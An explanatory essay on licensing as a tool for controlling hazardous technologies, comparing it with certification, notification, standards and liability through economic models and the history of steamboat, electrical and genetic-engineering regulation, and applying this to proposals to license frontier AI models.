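# Licensing Hazardous Technologies, and Whether Frontier AI Should Be Licensed

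## What is a licence, and how does it differ from other ways of controlling a hazard?

A licence is permission from a public authority, given case by case, to do something the law otherwise forbids. Governments use licences to decide who may drive a car, run a bank, sell a new medicine, operate a nuclear reactor or broadcast on a given radio frequency. Most goods and activities need no licence. A firm may design and sell a new bicycle or spreadsheet program without asking anyone, and the state steps in afterwards if the product breaks a rule or hurts somebody.

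Since 2023 some researchers, company heads and politicians have argued that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models should need permission too. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, presents licensing as one of several options, justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where other rules look inadequate. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete scheme, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs.

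### The default rule

An activity that requires a licence is unlawful by default, until an authority permits it, whereas other activities are lawful until an authority finds a reason to stop them.

In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the American law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) build this into a six-part definition. A permit is (1) a power that a statute gives to (2) an administrative agency, which (3) has discretion over its use, (4) answers to the courts for it, and (5) uses it to make an affirmative grant of (6) something the statute would otherwise prohibit. The last part is the most important. Suppose a company holds back a product until a government laboratory has tested it, though no statute prohibits selling it untested. The laboratory has no licensing power, however influential its opinion. When release waits for official consent that no law requires, the practice is called de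 facto licensing.

Whether a document is a licence doesn't depend on what it is called. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies work, defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, counts any decision that meets its definition as a permit, "regardless of how it is styled by the agency". The terms also vary between fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally reserves "authorization" for formal written permission and uses "approval" for lesser kinds of consent, whereas *Certified Safe* uses "approval regulation" to mean a regime in which nothing reaches the market without a regulator's explicit consent.

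The default rule also determines who bears the burden of proof. An applicant for a licence has to convince the authority, whereas a firm that needs no licence can carry on until the authority has made a case against it. For a well-understood product, this difference may mean little more than paperwork and delay. For a product whose dangers nobody can yet measure, it can determine whether the product is sold, because missing evidence keeps the product off the market if it needs a licence but leaves it on the market if it does not.

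Regulators have many options between a flat ban and a full exemption. ACUS distinguishes specific permits, for which an agency studies one applicant's plans and sets terms to suit, from general permits, which an agency issues on its own initiative for a whole category of activity. Anyone who fits the category may proceed with little or no further review, so a general permit allows the activity by default, and the loosest ones hardly differ from exemptions. ACUS favours specific permits where effects are large or vary a lot from one instance to the next, or where the agency needs detailed information about the people and activities it regulates. It favours general permits where effects are small and alike and the agency wants to keep entry easy. On ease of entry, Biber and Ruhl note that much of the cost of getting a permit, such as finding out what the agency wants and filling in its forms,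 is often fixed, so it weighs more on small firms than on large ones. Firms that already hold a permit also usually find renewal much easier. The proposals to license AI concern specific, case-by-case permits.

### The other tools

Pre-market approval is a licence for a product. The maker submits evidence to an authority and may sell the product only if the authority approves it. In the version *Certified Safe* describes, the maker must demonstrate the product's safety through experiments on it, and in some industries needs consent even to develop it.

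Certification is a finding by an authority, or a body it trusts, that a thing meets a stated standard. Its legal effect depends on the law around it. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses certification for the radio devices most likely to cause harmful interference. An accredited laboratory tests the device, and a certification body that the FCC recognises reviews the results and issues the certificate. Under the rules in the FCC's *Approval Guide*, such equipment must meet the technical requirements and have FCC authorization before anyone markets it, so the certificate works as a licence. A voluntary certificate is not a legal condition of marketing a product. Anderljung and colleagues class voluntary certification of AI developers with self-regulation, which they think is useful for building expertise and shared standards but probably too weak on its own for the most capable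 models.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its own product meets the standard, and the authority checks afterwards. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* reports that in the EU an authority must verify that a vehicle complies before the maker may market it, while an American maker certifies its own vehicles and markets them without approval. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, says it does not certify vehicles. It can, however, take any new car from a dealer's lot and test it, and a maker whose car fails faces large fines, according to the American Automotive Policy Council, an industry body. The council adds that many carmakers find the American system the more stringent of the two. Carmakers have an obvious interest in that claim, but it isn't absurd, since a maker that certifies its own cars cannot point to an official's approval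 when something goes wrong.

The FCC also offers self-certification alongside a stricter route. Under its *Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2021) procedure, the supplier takes the measurements itself and submits a sample or data only if the FCC asks.

Notification is a duty to inform the authority, after which the activity may go ahead unless the authority objects. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2016) handles some work in wetlands and waterways this way, where it expects minimal environmental harm. The developer files a notice before starting and, for most permits of this type, may proceed by default if the Corps doesn't answer within 45 days, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's summary of the permits that replaced the 2012 edition. But some of these notices demand detailed plans, as ACUS points out, and the developer may have to wait for express approval, which makes the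 notice an application in effect.

A safety standard specifies how a product must perform or how its maker must work. The other tools rely on standards, since officials need criteria for granting or refusing a licence. Standards can also be used on their own, with a supervisor who looks for breaches and punishes them. Anderljung and colleagues mention fines, public naming of offenders and, in the worst cases, exclusion from the market as penalties.

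Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It needs no specialist agency. The injured person goes to court and usually has to prove the harm and its cause, and often the defendant's carelessness.

In their ordinary forms the tools compare as follows.

| Tool | Who must act first | Who bears the burden of proof | What happens if the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The applicant, who asks for permission | The applicant | The activity stays forbidden |
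| Pre-market approval | The maker, who submits evidence about the product | The maker | The product stays off the market |
| Certification | The maker, who brings the product or test results to the certifier | The maker | There is no certificate; sales must wait only if the law makes one compulsory |
| Self-certification | The maker, who tests the product and declares that it complies | The maker must be able to back up its declaration; the authority must show a failure | Sales go ahead |
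| Notification | The person planning the activity, who informs the authority | The authority, which must find grounds to object | The activity goes ahead, usually after a waiting period |
| Safety standards | The authority, which writes the rule | The authority, which must show a breach | Existing rules still bind, but breaches go unpunished |
| Liability | The injured person, who sues | The injured person | Nothing changes, because the claim goes to a court |

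Legislators can change what happens when an authority does not respond to an application. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), which governs services in the EU, treats an authorisation as granted if the authority misses its deadline, unless an overriding reason of public interest justifies a different arrangement. A licence with that clause works much like a notification, because the applicant can go ahead unless the authority refuses in time. Without the clause, a slow or understaffed office keeps applicants and their customers waiting, but with it, the public is exposed to risks that nobody has examined.

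### What a licence can attach to

The object of a licence varies as much as its strictness, and everyday life has an example of each kind:

- a person: a driving licence;
- a firm: a bank's licence to take deposits;
- a site: permission to serve alcohol in a particular building;
- a product: approval to sell a new cough medicine;
- an activity: a permit to hold a parade on a public street;
- a resource: a local radio station's right to use its frequency.

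The risks a licence misses depend on what is licensed. A driving licence does not show that the car's brakes work, and approving a car does not prevent a drunk person from driving it, so governments control both drivers and cars to reduce road deaths. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the AI company or the activity, and could do so when a developer builds a model, when it releases one, or at both stages.

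### Hazard and scarcity

Governments license things for two separate reasons, and a rule that suits one can be useless for the other.

One reason to require a licence is that a hazardous thing can hurt people who had no say in its use, and the harm may be too large or too final for compensation to put right. The EU's services directive contains a strict version of this test. It lets a member state require prior authorisation only for an overriding reason of public interest, and only if no milder measure would do, in particular because an inspection afterwards would come too late to be of real use. Protecting outsiders does not explain every hazard licence, though. A bad medicine mainly hurts the patient who takes it, and the case for requiring approval relies on the patient's inability to judge what is in the pill.

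The other reason is scarcity. For example, two radio stations on the same frequency in the same town drown each other out, though neither is dangerous. The same directive covers this case in a separate article. Where scarce natural resources or technical capacity limit the number of authorisations, the authority must choose among the candidates by an impartial and public procedure, and grant the right for a limited period without automatic renewal.

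An authority that licenses because of a hazard should license every applicant that is safe enough, and the directive generally requires authorities to grant authorisation as soon as an applicant meets the conditions. An authority that licenses because of scarcity may have more qualified applicants than places, so it needs a way to choose among them. This is why governments can auction radio frequencies but do not auction safety approvals for reactors. The case for licensing AI rests on hazard rather than scarcity, since one company's model does not stop a rival's from working.

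### The terms for AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of data.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. *Certified Safe* uses nearly this definition. Anderljung and colleagues instead define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of their safeguards would apply before anyone knew whether the danger was real, and they conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulatory use. Some models will always meet the first definition, even if they are harmless, but the number that meet the second might go from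 none this year to dozens a few years later.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten; 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion operations. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify models that may advance the state of the art, but caution that better data and algorithms can also advance it. A compute threshold turns this suggestion into a rule by setting the amount above which legal duties apply.

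Deployment means making a model available to users, for example through a chatbot or an interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. It is distinct from internal use by the developer's staff. The distinction is less clear in practice, because developers often try a model out on a small scale and use it internally well before a wide release.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. *Certified Safe* describes having the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator can order a company to shut down a chatbot, but it has no comparable way to recall weights that strangers have already downloaded. A decision about open weights therefore has to be right the first time, unlike most decisions about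 products.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anderljung and colleagues think it is especially informative to ask which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how controllable it is. If AI models ever needed pre-market approval, evaluations would have to supply much of the evidence, as clinical trials do for drugs.

Governments regulate nuclear power, drugs, aircraft, chemicals and radio spectrum with different mixtures of these tools, and other technologies have spread with hardly any permission required. The harm those choices prevented and the losses they caused are the closest thing to evidence a government can have when it decides which tools, alone or in combination, fit frontier AI.

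## When is permission in advance better than paying for harm afterwards?

A firm that had to pay in full for every harm it caused would have a strong reason to be careful. It would weigh the cost of each precaution against the damages it was likely to avoid by taking it. Because those damages would equal the victims' losses, any precaution worth taking for the firm would also be worth taking for society. The economic case for acting in advance rests on the ways this can fail. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published 1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer can escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

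### Shavell's four conditions

One reason to prefer liability is that a firm generally understands its own product better than an official does and can pick the cheapest way to make it safer, whereas an official may demand the wrong precaution. Permission in advance can be better when the authority knows more, for example when the danger only shows up in data from many firms, or when finding it takes research that no single firm has a reason to fund. Frontier AI is a mixed case, because developers know their models best, while a government may know more about the weapons a model might help someone build.

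Liability also tends to cost less to run than licensing when accidents are rare. If a thousand firms do the same thing and one of them hurts somebody, the courts handle one lawsuit instead of a regulator reviewing a thousand applications.

The other two conditions favour regulation. A firm that cannot pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it, and so does a firm that victims are unlikely to sue. Victims may not know what made them ill, the illness may take decades to appear, or each victim may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

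Shavell suggested that existing practice broadly fits these conditions. Courts deal with most ordinary accidents, whose victims usually know who hurt them, and regulators deal with serious hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that either system could be better than the other, and that using both is generally better than relying on one. Regulators don't know enough about each firm's risk to set exactly the right rule, and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak on its own. If a rule sets a minimum for everyone, liability still gives an unusually dangerous firm some reason to do more.

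These arguments support acting before harm occurs, but a published safety standard also does that. Requiring a licence needs a further reason, such as the one in the EU's services directive, that an inspection afterwards would come too late.

### The firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm has $10bn, and its product has a 2% chance of causing $100bn of harm. A $1bn precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. This would prevent $1.5bn of expected harm (1.5% of $100bn), so the precaution is worth its cost to society. But no court can collect more than the $10bn the firm has, so the firm's expected payment is $0.2bn without the precaution and $0.05bn with it. A firm that cared only about money would not spend $1bn to save $0.15bn.

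On these numbers, the firm would need about $67bn for liability alone to make the precaution worthwhile. Even a firm with the full $100bn would skip the precaution if its victims had only a 50% chance of suing successfully, because its expected saving would then be $0.75bn. A court could correct for that by doubling the damages, but larger awards don't add any deterrence if the original damages would already bankrupt the firm. The example leaves out other motives, such as conscience, reputation and the managers' own safety, which are real but hard for a regulator to measure.

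Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy. If the firm had to insure itself for the full $100bn, an insurer that could see whether the firm had taken the precaution would charge about $2bn without it and $0.5bn with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. The firm would then save $1.5bn in premiums by spending $1bn on the precaution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on frontier AI, calls insurance the "de facto conduit" of the liability system and argues that liability without proof of fault generally makes insurers more effective as regulators. This remedy works only if the insurer understands the risk and can pay the claim. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where the worst harms could exceed any industry's ability to compensate and American law caps what operators owe.

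Liability also works only if courts can recognise carelessness. Kierans and colleagues recount a 1932 American case in which a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court ruled this way because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Courts can therefore demand more than an industry's usual practice, but they would find it harder to say what a careful AI developer should have done about a danger that researchers still dispute. The European Commission abandoned its proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, so it never reached the courts.

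The legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski also favour regulating AI in advance, according to *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), because it lets society decide together how systems should work and may prevent harm instead of compensating for it. Scherer adds that the difficulty of controlling an AI system once it is built does not make its development any harder to direct.

According to the literature review by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Immordino and colleagues used economic modelling in 2011 to show that it is best to leave low-risk products alone, impose rising fines on dangerous ones, and require strict authorisation when harm is likely and there is a limit on how much a firm can be fined. The case for requiring permission therefore depends on how many applicants are dangerous as well as on whether firms could pay for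 the harm.

### Approval as a test with two errors

An authority that approves products can mistakenly let a dangerous one through or stop a safe one. Suppose 100 firms each submit a product, and 5 of the products are dangerous. The authority's test stops 80% of the dangerous products and 10% of the safe ones. Each dangerous product that reaches the market costs society $10bn, and each safe one brings $0.5bn of benefit. The table compares this case with one in which only 0.5% of products are dangerous and everything else is the same.

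| Per 100 applications | 5% are dangerous | 0.5% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products stopped | 4 | 0.4 |
| Harm prevented | $40bn | $4bn |
| Safe products stopped | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Benefit lost | $4.75bn | about $5bn |
| Net effect of requiring approval | gain of about $35bn | loss of about $1bn |

The test is equally good in both columns, but the answer flips, because a rare danger leaves the authority little to catch while its false alarms stay almost as numerous. In general, approval is worthwhile when

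p × s × H > (1 − p) × f × B

where p is the share of applications that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous products the test stops, H the harm each would do, f the share of safe products the test stops by mistake, and B the benefit of a safe product. With the numbers above, approval breaks even when about 0.6% of the products are dangerous, or one in 160.

The size of the harm matters as much as its frequency. If each dangerous product did $100bn of harm instead of $10bn, approval would prevent $40bn of harm even at the lower danger rate, and would again be well worth it. Much of the disagreement about licensing AI is over how likely a model is to be dangerous (p) and how much harm a dangerous one would do (H), and nobody has measured either for models that don't exist yet. Two people can accept the same formula and the same test but reach opposite conclusions because one thinks that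 one model in 10,000 could cause a $100bn disaster and the other thinks that one in 100 could.

The example overstates the case for approval in some ways. It assumes that the review costs nothing and delays nobody. If delay destroyed a tenth of the value of each safe product that passed, the loss would be roughly another $4bn in either column, enough to make approval clearly harmful in the second. Economists have tried to measure this loss for drugs. The example also compares approval with no control at all. Where liability already deters most dangerous products, p is smaller and approval has less to add. But the example understates the case for approval in another way, because it takes the number of dangerous products as given. A firm that expects a serious review may fix its products before applying, or never develop the worst ones.

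Officials influence how often harmful products are approved and how often beneficial ones are kept off the market, but they face more blame for the first mistake. The victims of a bad approval are identifiable and angry, whereas people who would have benefited from a product that never appeared rarely find out. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions outsiders later judge with information she didn't have. In the model, she restricts or delays approvals even when she isn't waiting for new evidence.

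### Learning before and after release

A regulator can often withdraw a product after release, and it may learn more from a year of actual use than from any test. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; revised 2021) models this situation. A product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Evidence accumulates gradually, first from tests that the firm pays for and then, after release, from use. Under the best policy, the firm abandons the product if confidence that it is good falls below a low threshold and releases it once confidence reaches a high one. After release, the firm withdraws the product if confidence drops below a third threshold between those two.

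Without regulation or liability, the firm in this model would release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Strict liability, under which the firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless, solves this problem completely if the firm also captures all the benefit of a good product. The firm then receives all the gains and bears all the losses, so advance approval is unnecessary.

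The result changes when other people receive much of the benefit, as they do with a vaccine. Full liability then makes the firm bear all of the losses for only part of the gains, so it gives up testing too soon and withdraws the product too readily. Above a certain level of outside benefit, approval works better than liability. When the outside benefit is larger still, the paper recommends lifting liability altogether and making the approval standard more lenient than the regulator would otherwise choose, because a strict standard discourages firms from testing promising products. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that approval shields makers of medical devices from lawsuits, but in 2009 that it does not shield makers of drugs.

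Whether a product should need approval depends on its benefits as well as its dangers, because the model assumes that the firm controls how much testing takes place. Two further assumptions matter for catastrophic risks. The first is that the firm can pay whatever it owes, so the model leaves out Shavell's case of the bankrupt injurer, although Henry and colleagues cite separate work that favours mixing liability and regulation when injurers can escape suit or differ in wealth. The second is that harm builds up for as long as the product stays on the market, so a prompt withdrawal limits it. Henry and colleagues note that in a variant where the harm comes as a single event, liability no longer makes the firm withdraw the product, since the damage is already done, and the regulator has to order the withdrawal.

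Withdrawing approval can be expensive as well as late. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are costly to undo and whose side effects appear only after someone undertakes them. They work out when a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision, so that firms can invest with confidence. Such a promise would mean little for an open-weight AI model, because a regulator could not undo the release.

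Figueroa and colleagues, whose model is among the newest, ask whether the regulator or the firm should look for harm. They assume that the regulator cannot investigate until the product is on sale, and that time a firm's staff spend looking for harm is taken from developing the product. They argue that the job should go to whoever can do it at the lower cost. They would give it mainly to the regulator in aerospace, where methods for judging harm are well established and firms have few engineers to spare, and to the firms for digital platforms.

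Their more troubling result is that good regulation after release can remove a firm's reason to look for harm. If the regulator allows products whose dangers are unknown, a firm that discovers a danger gets only a fine. If the regulator bans such products but sets the highest possible fines for known dangers, a firm can avoid the ban by producing evidence, but the fine takes all its profit. To make firms investigate, the regulator must do something that looks inefficient, such as banning a low-risk product without proof of harm or keeping fines moderate for a high-risk one. A licence requirement gives firms much the same reason to investigate as the ban does. Each competing firm investigates less than a monopolist would, although several firms together may discover more, particularly when luck largely determines who wins the market.

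### How fast to adopt a technology nobody understands yet

When a technology could spread through the whole economy, a regulator also has to decide how fast to allow its adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so regulators learn about the risk by waiting. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where the possible damage is smallest.

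They illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is, and a 50% chance that any given sector cannot return to the old technology. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

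In the model, a technology that improves faster spreads more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement means a larger disaster, and a short delay matters less when the future is much richer. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

Private firms adopt too early because they count only their own share of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax on use in each sector, equal to the expected damage the firm ignores. If officials cannot set a separate tax for every sector, they could let low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and bar high-risk sectors until the danger looks small enough. This is closer to licensing certain uses than to licensing the technology itself. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt,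 stress how uncertain the numbers are, and acknowledge that early adoption might teach society something that waiting would not.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence of danger arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only through use, and more use reveals it sooner.

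An example loosely based on his two-period model shows the difference. A technology brings $1bn of benefit per period, but there is a 35% chance that it also does $3bn of damage per period. It loses $0.05bn per period on average, so a planner who could learn nothing would reject it. Suppose instead that one period of full use reveals for certain whether it is harmful, and society can then abandon it. The trial loses $0.05bn on average in the first period, but has a 65% chance of bringing a further $1bn in the second, so it is worth $0.6bn on average. If society could not go back, full adoption would lose $0.05bn on average in each period. Adopting at half scale would still be worth about $0.1bn, because it has an even chance of revealing a danger before society commits to the other half.

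Gans compares the best first-period pace with the pace a planner would choose if learning were impossible. The planner is "optimistic" if, before learning anything, they expect the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How the planner learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| From tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

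The two papers therefore disagree mostly about facts, particularly whether the dangers of AI can be found without releasing it. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for drugs and building codes, where a product behaves in use much as it did in the test. He expects it to work less well where the effects depend on how people respond, as with generative AI in schools or a new social media algorithm. Requiring approval for such products might prevent people from learning about their effects as well as preventing harm. However, testers can check before release for the dangers that worry most advocates of licensing, such as help with making a biological weapon, and nobody would want to discover those through use.

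*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology, which it cannot scale back, and by waiting. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares less about social losses, or more about gains, than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a cap on scaling in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns, gives the best guarantee for the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however strong its bias. The firm may go slower than the cap allows, for instance because bad news might arrive later. When it does, society can expect to do at least as well as if the firm had scaled up to the cap, so the regulator doesn't need to penalise caution or reward speed. The adjustable cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later without having bound itself in advance.

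Such a cap resembles a licence that covers one stage of scaling at a time, where permission for the next stage depends on what was learned in the last. Its advantage over a single approval is that the regulator doesn't have to decide at the outset whether the technology is safe. But the regulator must know how far each firm has scaled and be able to stop it from going further. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

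## Were steam power, electricity, genetic engineering and the internet ever licensed?

Governments have rarely licensed general-purpose technologies themselves, meaning those used across most of the economy, like steam power or electricity. More often they have licensed particular uses that were killing people. Opponents of licensing AI models take this as a precedent. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* compares regulating the technology itself to regulating the wind. It argues that governments regulated the effects of railways and telegraphs, such as rates, access and worker safety, but not the tracks, wires and switches.

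However, American law specified how thick the iron in steamboat boilers had to be, and from 1893 it required air brakes and automatic couplers on trains. Governments have also sometimes required permission for a technique regardless of its purpose, as the United States did for exporting strong encryption and the European Union still does for releasing genetically modified organisms.

### Steamboats

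Anyone in early nineteenth-century America could install a steam engine in a mill without federal permission. Steamboats attracted more attention because one explosion could kill over a hundred people. Several states passed laws, beginning with Alabama in 1826, but these laws had little effect, partly because most boats travelled between states (Mashaw 2008, *Administration and "The Democracy"*).

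Engineers did not know why boilers exploded. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive gas.

Congress passed its first safety law in July 1838, less than three months after all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Owners had to have the hull inspected every year and the boilers every six months, and had to show the certificates to renew the licence that coastal trading vessels already carried. Otherwise the Act relied on punishment after accidents. Courts were to treat a burst boiler as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise,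 and crew members whose carelessness killed someone could go to prison for manslaughter.

Both the inspections and the liability rules in this law failed. Federal judges, who often knew little about steamboats, appointed the inspectors, and the Act didn't define a sound boiler. Owners paid inspectors $5 per certificate and could look for the most lenient inspector across several ports. Liability failed much as Shavell's conditions would predict. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay. Federal prosecutors brought 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Insurance didn't make up for the weak liability rules, because by 1842 insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions.

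In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson after racing a rival. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that draws lessons for AI, reports that the boat had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and that at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stricter Act 33 days later, although a Senate committee had recommended many of its technical rules in 1840.

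The 1852 Act was a full licensing law. The U.S. Congress barred officials from granting a passenger steamboat any "license or other papers" until the boat complied. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee local inspectors, who received fixed pay. Each year the local inspectors tested every boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Every engine needed two safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not hold it shut to gain speed. If inspectors in one district ordered repairs, the owner could not ask those in another to relax the order.

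Engineers and pilots needed annual licences too. An engineer had to satisfy the inspectors about his character, habits, knowledge and experience, though Congress did not prescribe a course of study or an examination. The inspectors could withdraw the licence for negligence, but they had to give their reasons in writing, and the engineer could appeal.

The supervising inspectors reported that 1,571 people had died in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. Mashaw notes that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier figure would still leave a fall of about 60%.

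In a more careful test, Langlois and colleagues counted boiler explosions on the western rivers per million miles travelled by passengers and crew. The rate had already fallen from 0.080 to 0.008 between 1825 and 1852. They then used the years before the Act to estimate what would have happened without it.

| Year | Explosions per million person-miles | Expected without the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.0022 | 0.0095 |
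| 1856 | 0.0013 | 0.0064 |
| 1860 | 0.0022 | 0.0037 |

The rate was 77% below the expected level in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, so the later Act seems largely to have brought forward an improvement that was already under way. The paper found no effect from the 1838 Act. It gives much of the credit for the later Act's effect to the pressure test, but suggests that government research on boilers may have mattered more than the rules. Its method can't entirely separate the effect of the later Act from that of other changes around the same time, such as new pumps that kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked. The paper is an unpublished first draft, and it leaves out fires and collisions.

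Contemporaries were divided. In an 1853 letter printed in Scientific American as *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer complained that politicians had already replaced capable supervising inspectors with men who could not stop a steamboat's engines "to save their lives". Licensing engineers also does little to prevent accidents caused by weak metal. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents*, from the same year, reported that a flue had burst on the *New World* and killed at least seven people, although the boat's engineer was among the most experienced in the country.

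The worst disaster came in April 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1,500 to over 1,700. The boat had been breaking the existing rules, so the Act of 1871 focused on enforcement. It put inspection under a single national service and extended licensing to captains and chief mates. The Waterways Journal, a trade paper, reports that the death rate fell over 30 years from one in 55,174 people carried to one in 1.7 million, though better boats must account for part of that drop.

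Central control did not end lax inspection. In 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* burned in New York and more than 1,000 people died. Many of them had relied on rotten life jackets that an inspector had passed weeks earlier. President Theodore Roosevelt ordered "a searching investigation" of the rest of the inspection service, in a letter that the U.S. Coast Guard has republished with the official report.

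### Boilers on land

Factory boilers came under control later and more gradually. Private firms such as Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, insured and inspected them. Massachusetts introduced a compulsory code after a boiler explosion at a Brockton shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code in 1915, which most states later wrote into law. An owner may now need a certificate for a particular boiler, but steam power as such has never needed a licence.

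A government can also stifle a technology without licensing it. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles per hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Heavy steam engines had killed people on narrow roads, but owners of horse-drawn carriages and railways had also lobbied for strict limits. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats the law as a failure because Parliament did not anticipate how quickly vehicles would improve. The low speed limits lasted until 1896.

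### Electricity

Electrical accidents usually killed one person or burned down one building at a time, so insurers could learn from many small losses how to make installations safe. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, published wiring rules, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed them. Insurers also backed Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in 1894, which tested wires, switches and sockets and published lists of those that passed. The National Electrical Code followed in 1897.

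Cities and states copied the code into law, and many also licensed electricians and required inspections of new wiring. UL certification is voluntary in principle, but codes, insurers and retailers can make it compulsory in practice by insisting on tested products. The system relies on honest manufacturers and a vigilant laboratory. Federal Pacific Electric, an American manufacturer, put UL labels on circuit breakers that had not properly passed UL's tests, and the breakers were installed in millions of homes.

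Electricity companies did need permission, mainly because of scarcity rather than hazard. A street has room for only so many sets of wires, so a company needed a franchise, a city's grant of the right to use its streets. From 1907 American states began setting up commissions to control utilities' prices, and many of these commissions later decided which companies could enter the market. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, had asked for state regulation in 1898 in return for protection from competitors. The economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states in 1962 and found that early regulation had made little difference to prices. In Britain, critics blamed an Act of 1882 for scaring off investors, because it let towns buy out a supplier after 21 years. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888.

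Businesses also used safety fears for commercial ends. After several people died from contact with overhead wires in New York in 1889, the city forced companies to bury their lines. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, campaigned instead to ban alternating current, which his rivals sold and which later became the standard. If one office had been able to approve or refuse whole electrical technologies, it would have been an obvious place for him to lobby.

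### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that altered microbes might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers worldwide to suspend certain experiments. Vermeer (2024) reports in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research institute RAND, that all academic and industrial laboratories complied. About 140 people, among them lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed that the work should resume under restrictions.

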